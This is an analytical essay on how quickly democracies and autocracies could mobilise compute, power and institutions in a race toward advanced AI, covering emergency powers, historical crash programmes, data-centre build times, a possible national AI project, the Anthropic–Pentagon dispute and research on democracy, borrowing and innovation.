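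Governments could speed up construction without spending much. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing the usual state tax breaks would cost it $338 million. Cutting a year from permits and grid connections would therefore be worth more to developers than most subsidies. Governments can also provide land. The Energy Department has leased part of a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio for a campus where OpenAI has agreed to rent 8 gigawatts of capacity.

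### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act is the strongest tool an American president has without new legislation. It allows the president to make companies fill government orders before those of other customers, to control the distribution of scarce materials, and to finance new production. During the covid pandemic, the first Trump administration used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required companies to notify the government before training models above 10^26 calculations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed one way to open the response window earlier.

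The same act might allow a president to concentrate compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could claim so many chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much of the effect of nationalisation without the government owning the companies. A literal reading of the act seems to permit this, but lawyers disagree about whether it would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. In the best-known precedent, Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months.

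Presidents have stretched the act a long way. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. In November 2026, defence officials reportedly discussed using the act as leverage on Nvidia's board, which had just lost Jensen Huang as chief executive. The act doesn't let a president choose a company's boss, but Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying the government could have made Nvidia shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the talks took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

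The act also lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defence, with the government's approval, and use them as a defence against antitrust claims. AI companies could share security methods, or even divide up research, much sooner this way than through a merger.

### The American task force

The United States has no plan for mobilising its AI industry but has started to discuss one. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The deadline is 1 February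 2027 if counted from the announcement.

The task force has no new legal powers and can only coordinate and recommend. It will consider whether AI companies should have to report security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards to the government. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it is also looking at how the government could respond better with its existing authority, and that Clayton believes "the risk of not being first is high". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the initiative lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress.

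Four months is quick for a government review, but it would use up more than a fifth of an 18-month window before anyone made a decision. The report will be more useful if it is finished before a window opens and settles who may order what.

### How long past crash programmes took

Four famous programmes give some idea of how fast governments can move. For each, the table shows the time from the first clear signal to a full commitment, and from that commitment to the result.

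| Programme | Signal to commitment | Commitment to result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 37 months (August 1939 to September 1942) | 34 months (to July 1945) | About $2 billion, or 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Two weeks (August 1945) | 48 months (to August 1949) | No reliable figure |
| American Moon landing | 43 months (October 1957 to May 1961) | 98 months (to July 1969) | About $25 billion, or 0.4% of GDP in the peak year |
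| Operation Warp Speed | 4 months (January to May 2020) | 7 months (to December 2020) | About $18 billion, or under 0.1% of one year's GDP |

The two peak-year shares come from a 2009 comparison by the Congressional Research Service. In today's American economy, 0.4% of GDP is about $130 billion a year. The largest American technology companies will spend about five times as much on computing in 2026, so a government that matched the Manhattan Project's share would be adding to private spending that is already larger.

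The United States took longer to commit to the atomic bomb than to build it. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which got $6,000 for its first experiments. The work stayed small until British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible in time for the war. The army took control in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command that September. Groves built enormous factories for several methods of making bomb material at once, before anybody knew which would work. When copper was scarce, the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to make electromagnets. The scientists still lost time in 1944, when they found that their first design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work.

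Stalin committed to a full-scale bomb program within two weeks of Hiroshima because the signal was unmistakable. Soviet physicists had been working on a small scale since 1943, and spies had given them the American design. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. A uranium shortage and the time it took to build reactors still slowed them down, so the stolen design didn't remove the need for factories. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have an easier time, provided they already had enough chips to run it.

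After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States could launch its own in under four months because the army already had a suitable rocket. The Moon landing needed new rockets, spacecraft and launch sites, and came more than eight years after President Kennedy proposed it in May 1961. A fire that killed three astronauts in 1967 stopped crewed flights for almost 21 months. Engineers made up some time by testing all the stages of the Moon rocket together instead of one by one.

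Operation Warp Speed is the only one of the four that would have fitted within 18 months. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, the American government announced the programme in May, and regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use in December. The government paid for doses and factories before it knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing didn't have to wait for the trials. But this was possible only because companies already had laboratories, staff and years of research on similar vaccines.

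A democracy that wanted to hurry towards advanced AI would be closer to Warp Speed's position than to Roosevelt's in 1939, because the companies, data centres and researchers already exist. However, a vaccine developer knows what success looks like and how to test for it, while nobody knows exactly what research is still missing for advanced AI. The government mainly helped in 2020 by removing financial risk, but the leading AI companies seem to need chips more than money.

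### How far behind was the second country?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a table of when countries first had various strategic technologies. These are the dates for the first two countries to have each one, which are always the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 year |
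| Satellite launch | 1957 | 1958 | Under 1 year |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | Under 1 year |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 5 years |

Bostrom uses the table to consider whether one project could get so far ahead that it had no competition. If the change from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. In Bostrom's intermediate case, where it takes months to years, either outcome is possible. Most sources now put the United States' lead at four to eight months, which is at the short end of the lags in the table.

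Six races between the same two countries are not much evidence, and the table mixes different situations. In four of the six, the second country was at most about a year behind because it had been working on the technology all along, and it would probably have succeeded at about the same time if the first had failed. Only the atomic bomb comes close to showing a country mobilising in response to another's success, and that took four years. The table also understates the Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb, since the 1953 device was a limited design and a full two-stage bomb followed only in 1955.

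A follower that wants to react within a year must already have its own programme running. China has one, but most democracies other than the United States do not, at least at the frontier.

### What fits inside the window

Most data centres and chip factories take too long to build to be ready in a short window. According to the RAND report by Sytsma, a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years and a chip factory 2.5 to 6.5 years. If build times were spread evenly over these ranges, about 6% of data centres and no chip factories would be ready within an 18-month window, even if the government ordered them on the first day. Three months of deliberation would reduce the 6% to zero. In a five-year window, 88% of data centres and 63% of chip factories ordered on the first day would be ready.

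American data centres are built faster than that spread suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the median time from project approval to the first chips running is 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the time needed to find land and get planning permission. OpenAI had the first phase at Abilene running in 13 months.

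Power often takes longest. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that building a data center's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. In 2024, a typical new power source of more than 20 megawatts waited 30 months for permission to join the American grid and another 35 to begin commercial operation. Developers can avoid this wait by burning gas on site, but even that takes one to two years to arrange. Large turbines now take two or three years to arrive, and one of the biggest manufacturers is sold out through 2028. Emergency powers could move a priority project to the front of the queue, but they can't supply turbines that haven't been built.

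The next table adds three months for the government's decision to each construction time and compares the total with windows of 6, 18 and 60 months. The second row relies on Epoch AI, which tracks the largest American sites by satellite and assumes that operation begins about 150 days after a roof is finished.

| Action | Time including the decision | 6 months | 18 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
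| Reassigning existing chips | Just over 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finishing a data centre that already has a roof | About 8 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Building as fast as at Abilene | 16 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical American data centre | 27 months | No | No | Yes |
| Typical German data centre | 45 months | No | No | Yes |
| Chip factory | 33 to 81 months | No | No | Only the faster ones |
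| New power source on the American grid | 68 months | No | No | No |

The buildings under construction when the window opens matter more than any the government could order afterwards. Companies are already building so much that a great deal of new compute would arrive during an 18-month window without government help, and officials could decide who uses it.

Existing chips are the one large resource that a government could move immediately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and that the United States hosts about three-quarters. A project that somehow got all the compute in the country would have about three times as much as Google. Under the rough rule used earlier, that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of lead, tripling it would be worth about five months. The real gain would be smaller, because the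 chips differ in type and location, and software written for one type may need rewriting for another. The combined chips would be easier to use for many separate experiments than for one very large training run.

The chips also have other users. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank in Washington, reports that Anthropic limited its customers' use at peak hours because it was short of compute, and that Google's chief executive called his company "supply constrained". Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, now costs more than it did several years ago. If the government took 5 gigawatts of data centres for a year, somebody would have to cover the lost revenue, which would be about $120 billion at the rate in the Carnegie paper. This is nearly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. Businesses and hospitals that depend on AI would also lose part of their service.

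How much a country could spend is very uncertain. Sytsma simulates annual spending on AI infrastructure from 0.3% of GDP, close to business as usual, to 10%, a wartime mobilisation that would cost the United States more than $3 trillion a year. In an 18-month window, most of that money would only bid up the price of chips and turbines that manufacturers can't produce any faster.

### One national project or several companies?

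Some people want the government to combine frontier AI development in a single project. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The idea also has supporters who care less about China. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that the government should take AI companies from their owners because the companies control a dangerous technology and are becoming part of the security state.

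Pooling compute is the clearest advantage of a national project, worth at most about five months by the estimate above. The project could also stop three American companies from running similar experiments in secret from one another, and reduce the pressure on each to release a model before the others do.

Better security could be worth more. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop foreign governments from stealing their models' weights without their own government's help. If China stole the best model's weights, it would erase much of the lead. But a government can help guard a company's data centres without taking over its research. Centralising the research wouldn't guarantee protection from spies either. The Soviet Union obtained the bomb's design despite the Manhattan Project's extreme secrecy.

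Under a central project, the country would mainly lose competition. If one of the three leading American developers chooses a bad research direction, the others may not. A central project could keep several approaches going, as Groves did on the Manhattan Project. But it would need a leader willing to fund methods that might fail, and officials who must defend their spending may prefer one plan. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the proposals as the latest in a long series of demands to put powerful new technologies under central control. The free-market think tank opposes all of them.

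Reorganisation would also take time. Researchers would have to get security clearances, and some would refuse to work for the military or for a particular president. Engineers would have to combine computer systems that rival companies built separately. If all this delayed work by more than the five months that pooled compute might save, the project would slow the country down. The project would help more in a long window, because the disruption comes early and the benefits last for years.

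A national project would also be hard to hide, and rivals would treat it as a signal. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped releasing models and their researchers moved to a military site, China's leaders would know that the US government thought a decisive gain was near, and their time to respond would begin that same week.

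A single frontier project also risks concentrating power, because whoever controlled it would have no domestic competitor to expose abuses or offer an alternative. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes safeguards in case it happens. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of a new model. Staff could trigger an emergency pause and dissent through a protected channel, and the project would have a plan for responding to an attempted power grab by insiders. It would also keep the option of giving up speed if the technology couldn't be made safe.

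Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an urgent warning system for dangerous AI capabilities, along with routine reports every quarter and after each set increase in compute. This would give governments more time to respond under any arrangement. American intelligence agencies have had a similar system since 1959, in which urgent warnings override all other messages. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

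These safeguards depend heavily on Congress, whose power to check the president has fallen sharply, according to V-Dem data. A central project is therefore most dangerous when the institutions that should supervise it are weak. The current administration doesn't seem to want one anyway. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that he hoped the government would not take ownership stakes in AI companies (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). But the government already owns shares in 40 companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Views on ownership could change quickly after a frightening breakthrough.

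If the window is 18 months or less, a lighter arrangement looks better than a full merger. The government could leave the research teams where they are while protecting the companies' model weights, giving the most promising projects priority access to new chips, and allowing competitors to share security and safety research.

### Is a democracy first if one of its companies is?

A government may have less control over its country's AI companies than the phrase "American AI" suggests. The best evidence is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

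Anthropic supplied Claude to the military under a contract worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

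The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain and ordered defence contractors to end all commercial activity with it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. The order threatened much more than $200 million, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon. Officials normally reserve such designations for foreign adversaries.

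Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the department had retaliated against a critic, and noted that it had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

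The appeals court's reasoning gives the government a good deal of power. The relevant law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the supplier need not have bad intent. It was enough that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court accepted the department's worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that officials could now use the same argument against other suppliers they dislike.

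In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

In practice, the government controlled its own purchases and strongly influenced those of its contractors. It neither got Anthropic to change its terms nor took the model. Agencies kept using a government version of Claude after the designation, which showed how much the government wanted the product. Anthropic also kept advancing despite the punishment, releasing Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2 in the same year.

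The dispute lasted longer than a government might have to respond. Ten months after Hegseth's January instruction, the courts still hadn't settled whether the government could exclude Anthropic, a much smaller step than directing its research. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he resigned, after calls from Trump and a campaign by cabinet members. Informal pressure can work much faster than the law, though it probably works best when the company has its own reasons to agree, as Nvidia's board may have had.

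If Anthropic or OpenAI develops advanced AI first, a democracy would be first in the sense that its laws would apply to the developer and its government could keep the system from rivals. But the government could not automatically use the system as it liked. Many people would count that as an advantage, because the uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, are among the reasons people fear an autocracy being first. Still, a private veto is a weak substitute for a democratic one, because voters can't remove Anthropic's management and another supplier may agree to the uses Anthropic refused.

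Chinese companies would find it harder to refuse their government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and they cannot challenge an order in an independent court. If a Chinese company developed advanced AI first, the Chinese government would probably have full access to it within days.

### Pooling compute among allies

An alliance of democracies would add very little compute in the short run. The United States hosts about 75% of the world's advanced AI compute, China about 14% and the European Union less than 5%. Adding all of the EU's compute to the American total would increase it by less than 7%, which would add about nine days of lead by the same rough rule. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and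 South Korea have no publicly known major clusters.

Allies matter more if the time to respond is long. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the United States will run into limits on power, permits and public tolerance for data centres, and that allies can supply sites, electricity, capital and parts of the supply chain. It proposes that the countries approve one another's investments faster, set a joint policy on critical minerals, share research on safety and security, and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. Canada and Finland already rank well in its list of places to build, partly because of their cheap electricity and cool weather.

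The fastest place to build in that ranking, the United Arab Emirates, is an autocracy. Officials there can tell state-owned utilities to connect a data centre first. Its advantage over the United States is only two months and depends on peace in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long war with Iran would drop the Emirates from first to sixth of the ten countries they studied. A foreign government could also inspect or seize chips on its territory, or cut their power, when the owners needed them most.

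Smaller democracies have similar reasons to be wary of depending on Washington. Hosting an American company's data centre brings tax revenue and some influence over how people use it, but no control over the models inside, which soon go out of date without the developer's updates. The Carnegie paper compares a bloc of host countries to OPEC, the group of oil exporters. Even a few per cent of the world's compute would give the bloc bargaining power if its members could credibly threaten to switch it off.

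Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how such partnerships can end badly. Its scientists were ahead of the Americans in 1941. In August 1943 the two governments agreed at Quebec to combine their efforts, and British physicists went to work on the American project. But in 1946, a year after the first test, Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets, even with allies. Britain had to build its own factories and did not test a bomb until October 1952.

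## Whether democracies are better or worse at technological races

American companies lead in AI, but the United States is also large, rich and allied with the countries that make the best chips, so their lead doesn't show that democracy helped them. Germany, Japan and Canada are rich democracies too, and none of them has a model at the frontier. To isolate the effect of democracy, researchers therefore compare many countries over long periods. They have found fairly good evidence that democracy helps economic growth over decades, and mixed evidence on borrowing and innovation. There is little evidence about races that last only a year or two.

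### Borrowing money

Governments that can borrow cheaply can keep up a long contest without ruining their economies. Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that this favours democracies. No court can force a government to repay its debts, but voters, or a parliament that controls taxes, can punish a ruler who defaults. Lenders therefore accept lower interest rates, and the government can raise more money from an economy of the same size. It can also borrow in a crisis and repay slowly from moderate taxes, which does less damage than a sudden large tax rise.

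The older case is the rivalry between England (later Britain) and France from 1688 to 1815. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled public finance and lenders came to trust the government. France had a much larger population, but its kings defaulted repeatedly and paid more to borrow. A debt crisis forced Louis XVI to summon the assembly that began the French Revolution. The other case is the Cold War. The United States could borrow for its military build-up in the 1980s, while the Soviet Union had to take more of the money from consumption and investment. Soviet citizens had good reason not to lend freely, since their government had suspended repayment in 1957 of bonds it had pressed them to buy.

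Two cases are too few to separate the effect of institutions from other causes. The United States had a much bigger economy than the Soviet Union and richer allies. Eighteenth-century Britain limited its kings but let very few people vote, so it is better evidence for limited government than for democracy. Limited government and democracy can have opposite effects on lenders. Kalyanpur's review *Does Democracy Pay?* describes a study of 26 countries between 1800 and 1920 in which borrowing costs rose for decades after governments extended the vote. Poorer voters had less reason than wealthy bondholders to insist on repayment. *Democracy, Autocracy, and Sovereign Debt* compares 27 countries that imported capital between 1870 and 1913, and finds that democracies paid 5.7% more on their debt than autocracies.

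Early studies of more recent data found that democracies got no better credit ratings than similar autocracies. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, then examined which countries could borrow at all. Between 1987 and 2003, 67% of democracies had a rating in an average year, compared with 17% of autocracies. The rated autocracies were mostly oil-rich kingdoms or stable states with important markets, including China. Comparing only rated countries therefore leaves out the autocracies that investors trusted least.

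Beaulieu and colleagues corrected for this with a two-step model covering 1963 to 2008. It first estimates a country's chance of having a rating, then the rating itself. Democracies were more likely to have a rating in every version of the model. They also had better ratings when the model controlled for the size of the economy, but not when it controlled for income per person. Beaulieu and colleagues prefer to control for the size of the economy because they think democracy makes countries richer, so controlling for income per person hides part of democracy's effect. But if rich countries are simply safer borrowers, the better ratings come from wealth.

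Democracies' advantage in borrowing may also depend on US interest rates. *Contingent Advantage?* (Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen, 2019) studied 245,000 bond issues by 131 governments from 1990 to 2016. When ten-year US Treasury bonds paid about 7%, a large increase in democracy (one standard deviation) raised a developing country's chance of issuing bonds in a given month by 24 percentage points. When Treasuries paid about 5% or less, the same increase made no difference, because investors looking for higher returns stopped worrying about politics. The study leaves out the United States, whose debt is the safe alternative to other governments' bonds.

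Investors may care more about whether a government is transparent about its debt than whether it is democratic. *Democracy, public debt transparency, and sovereign creditworthiness* finds that developing countries with transparent public debt are more creditworthy, that this transparency doesn't depend on democracy, and that regime type matters little to creditworthiness once the model includes transparency.

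Democracies' advantage in borrowing is probably small for advanced AI. China is one of the autocracies that can borrow, and private companies pay for most frontier development in the United States. Beaulieu and colleagues warn that their argument doesn't clearly extend to private investment. A democracy may be less likely to seize a finished project, but an autocracy can more easily override property owners, which would help it build data centres and power lines quickly. Borrowing would matter more if governments took over the funding, and so would the condition of American institutions. Kalyanpur cites research finding that credit ratings tended to fall in countries whose democracies eroded.

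### Innovation

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that free criticism helps societies find and correct their mistakes. Economists have turned this into the "Popper hypothesis" that democracy causes innovation, and have tested it mainly with patent data.

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) compared countries that became more democratic with countries that didn't, before and after the change. It found that democratic countries innovated more, but that democracy itself had no direct positive effect. *The impacts of democracy on innovation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used a different statistical method and reached the opposite conclusion. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation* (Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim, 2024) tried to explain the conflict by looking for indirect effects.

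| Study | Data | Measure of innovation | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156 countries, 1964–2010 | Number, citations and originality of patents | No direct positive effect |
| Wang and colleagues | 132 countries, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Positive |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121 countries, 2000–2010 | Patents granted in the United States | Positive through free information, but no direct benefit |

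Yoon and colleagues find that democracy leads to a freer press, which leads to more patents, probably because inventors can find and combine more ideas. They calculate that a country moving from clear autocracy to clear democracy, a move of 12 points on a 21-point scale, would produce about 6.9% more patents through indirect effects. Most of that increase comes from free information and very little from pro-market laws.

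But the same paper estimates that democracy's direct effect is negative and several times larger. The two effects add up to −0.029 per point, or about 30% fewer patents for the same 12-point change. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly half as many patents to 5% more. So the paper supports the view that free information helps innovation, but not that democracy as a whole does.

Academic freedom seems to have a clearer effect on innovation than democracy as a whole. David Audretsch and colleagues studied academic freedom in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. According to Academe Blog's *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (2023), they estimate that a decade of decline in academic freedom reduced the world's patents by 4.0% to 6.7% and its patent citations by 5.9% to 23.5%. Countries that restrict universities often change in other ways at the same time, so the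 effect of academic freedom is hard to isolate.

Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI. Companies keep much of their best work secret, and a count of patents gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. The studies also compare national averages, but a handful of companies will probably determine who develops advanced AI first. A country could have a mediocre record in most fields and still have one of those companies.

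Open science also helps rivals, as it did when Google published the transformer. Freedom to publish may therefore speed up AI everywhere without lengthening a democracy's lead. It adds more to that lead when it attracts researchers from abroad, and American universities and companies have attracted many of China's best.

### Economic growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known evidence for a democratic advantage. It found that countries that became democracies between 1960 and 2010 ended up with GDP per person about 20% higher than they would otherwise have had. The gain seems to come from more investment in capital, schooling and health.

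Countries often become democratic during an economic crisis, so their growth afterwards could be an ordinary recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore controlled for each country's permanent characteristics and recent GDP. They also compared new democracies with countries that had been about as likely to democratise but did not. Finally, because democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, they used neighbours' changes of regime to predict a country's own. All three methods gave similar results.

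The economic gain from democracy arrives slowly. Democracy Digest's *Democracy fosters economic growth (but democratization is no walk in the park)* quotes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology summary that puts it at 20% over 25 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, or 1.1% more income after 18 months. Even this overstates what a government could use in a race, because new schools take many years to produce AI researchers.

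The estimate also comes entirely from countries that changed regime. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026), which repeats the analysis with newer methods and gets a similar immediate effect, counts only 73 such countries out of 148. The United States was a democracy throughout the period and China an autocracy, so neither country's history provides evidence of how a change of regime would affect it.

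In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) challenge the division of the world into democracies and autocracies by adding a third group, hybrid regimes, which combine elections with weak limits on those in power. In data for about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, democracies and full autocracies had about the same GDP per person, while hybrid regimes had about 20% less. They argue that in hybrid regimes several groups compete to extract money and nobody has both the power and the incentive to stop them.

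If Campos and colleagues are right, the United States would lose more from a partial decline in democracy than from being a different kind of stable regime. They count a country as a democracy only if it passes tests on three indices, including a "Free" rating from Freedom House, so a country can become a hybrid while still holding competitive elections. But they measure a long-run loss, and many of the hybrid regimes in their data were much poorer than the United States.

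### Can autocracies innovate in AI?

Autocracies can innovate in at least one kind of AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They combined news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest with records of almost 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition and more cameras. The companies that won contracts then produced about 49% more software products over two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

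The technology also seems to have worked as the government intended. Certain weather makes protests more likely, but Beraja and colleagues found that this effect was smaller in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. The purchases therefore helped protect the regime, which could go on buying. This contradicts the idea that an autocracy must eventually choose between political control and innovation.

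A company that wins a contract may already have been about to grow, although the study checks for earlier differences. The number of software products also doesn't measure their quality. More importantly, Beraja and colleagues didn't compare China with a democracy, so their results show that spending on repression can fund innovation, but not that autocracies innovate faster.

Only part of this carries over to general-purpose AI. Facial recognition suits the Chinese state unusually well because the police are a major customer and hold the data that developers need, such as video linked to people's identities. General-purpose models are trained mostly on text and on tasks with checkable answers, and the state has no comparable store of those. Police contracts also can't supply the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack.

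Chinese chatbot developers also have to spend time making sure their models avoid forbidden subjects, a problem that developers of facial recognition systems don't have. This handicap can't be very large, because Chinese models are close to the frontier. A state can still help its companies survive a price war by promising to buy AI, and China's AI+ programme may do this for developers of general-purpose models.

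### Deciding quickly and hearing bad news

Many people think autocracies have an advantage because one leader can decide and everyone else must follow. In *The 30-Day problem*, an essay published by the University of Oxford's school of government, the public policy student Lorna Enow starts from a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She gives a hypothetical example in which China decides on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and has it running nationwide by Friday. A democracy, she says, would have to deal with privacy law, procurement rules and the legislature.

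Enow thinks democracies can speed up without giving up these checks. Legislatures could set broad limits and let standing groups of experts make technical decisions within them, subject to later audit. The European Union's AI Act already sorts uses of AI by risk, so that low-risk ones can go ahead once they meet a basic standard. These ideas would shorten mobilisation time only if a government adopted them before the response window opened. They also concern the use of existing AI, and a country whose government deploys models slowly may still have the company that develops the best ones.

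In the covid pandemic, China's central government moved very fast once it decided to act, but it had lost weeks because local officials suppressed warnings. On 23 January 2020, it locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, and a hospital was built there in about ten days. But doctors had noticed the disease in December, and the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Officials didn't publicly confirm that the disease spread between people until 20 January. Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer with three weeks.

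Democracies lost weeks too, with much less excuse, since they could see what was happening in Wuhan. Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues (2020) studied members of the OECD, which are mostly rich democracies, and found that the stronger democracies were slower to impose restrictions and more likely to copy other countries. Most governments adopted similar measures within about two weeks of one another in March. The study covers hardly any autocracies, so it is weak evidence about how they would compare, but it does show that democracies can move in days when the danger is obvious and their neighbours are already acting.

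The race for a vaccine is closer to a technological race. China approved a vaccine for its armed forces in June 2020, and Russia registered one for general use in August, both before large trials had finished. The United States authorised its first in December, after a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers showed it was about 95% effective. One of China's main vaccines was only about 51% effective against symptomatic illness in a Brazilian trial, although Russia's did well. Companies in democracies were therefore the first to prove that a vaccine worked, although autocracies had approved theirs earlier. China kept its strict lockdown policy until December 2022, when it dropped most of it within weeks of street protests, while many old people were still not fully vaccinated.

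Autocracies have made much worse mistakes for the same reason. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The state took grain based on these figures, and tens of millions of people starved. An official running a failing AI project has a similar incentive to hide the problem from a leader who wants success.

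von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research that credits democracies with better decisions because critics can speak and leaders can lose office. Democracies have won most of their wars, for example, but partly because they are careful about which wars they start. Some researchers attribute the victories to better-educated soldiers and good relations between generals and politicians, which democracies tend to have but autocracies can have too.

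von Knebel also thinks that AI could remove this advantage by helping autocrats to process information. AI could check reported harvests against satellite images, for instance. It would help less where the only information comes from people who are afraid to give it. And a government would need the AI before it could benefit, so this is more relevant to how an autocracy would use advanced AI than to whether it would develop it first.

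Free speech doesn't guarantee that a democratic government will act on what people tell it. Einstein's warning about the atomic bomb was correct, but the United States still took about three years to commit fully to building one.

### How the response window changes the answer

The time available to respond probably determines which system has the advantage. Cheap credit, open science and the correction of mistakes take years to produce their benefits, while central command can produce results within weeks if the leader chooses correctly. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured countries racing to develop a technology within a fixed time.

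As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a democracy and an autocracy each have an even chance of choosing the right plan first time, and any plan takes three months to carry out. The autocracy decides in two weeks but takes 18 months to admit a mistake. The democracy decides in four months and notices a mistake after three more.

| | Autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes if the first plan is right | 3.5 months | 7 months |
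| Finishes if the first plan is wrong | 21.5 months | 10 months |
| Chance of finishing within 6 months | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of finishing within 18 months | 50% | 100% |
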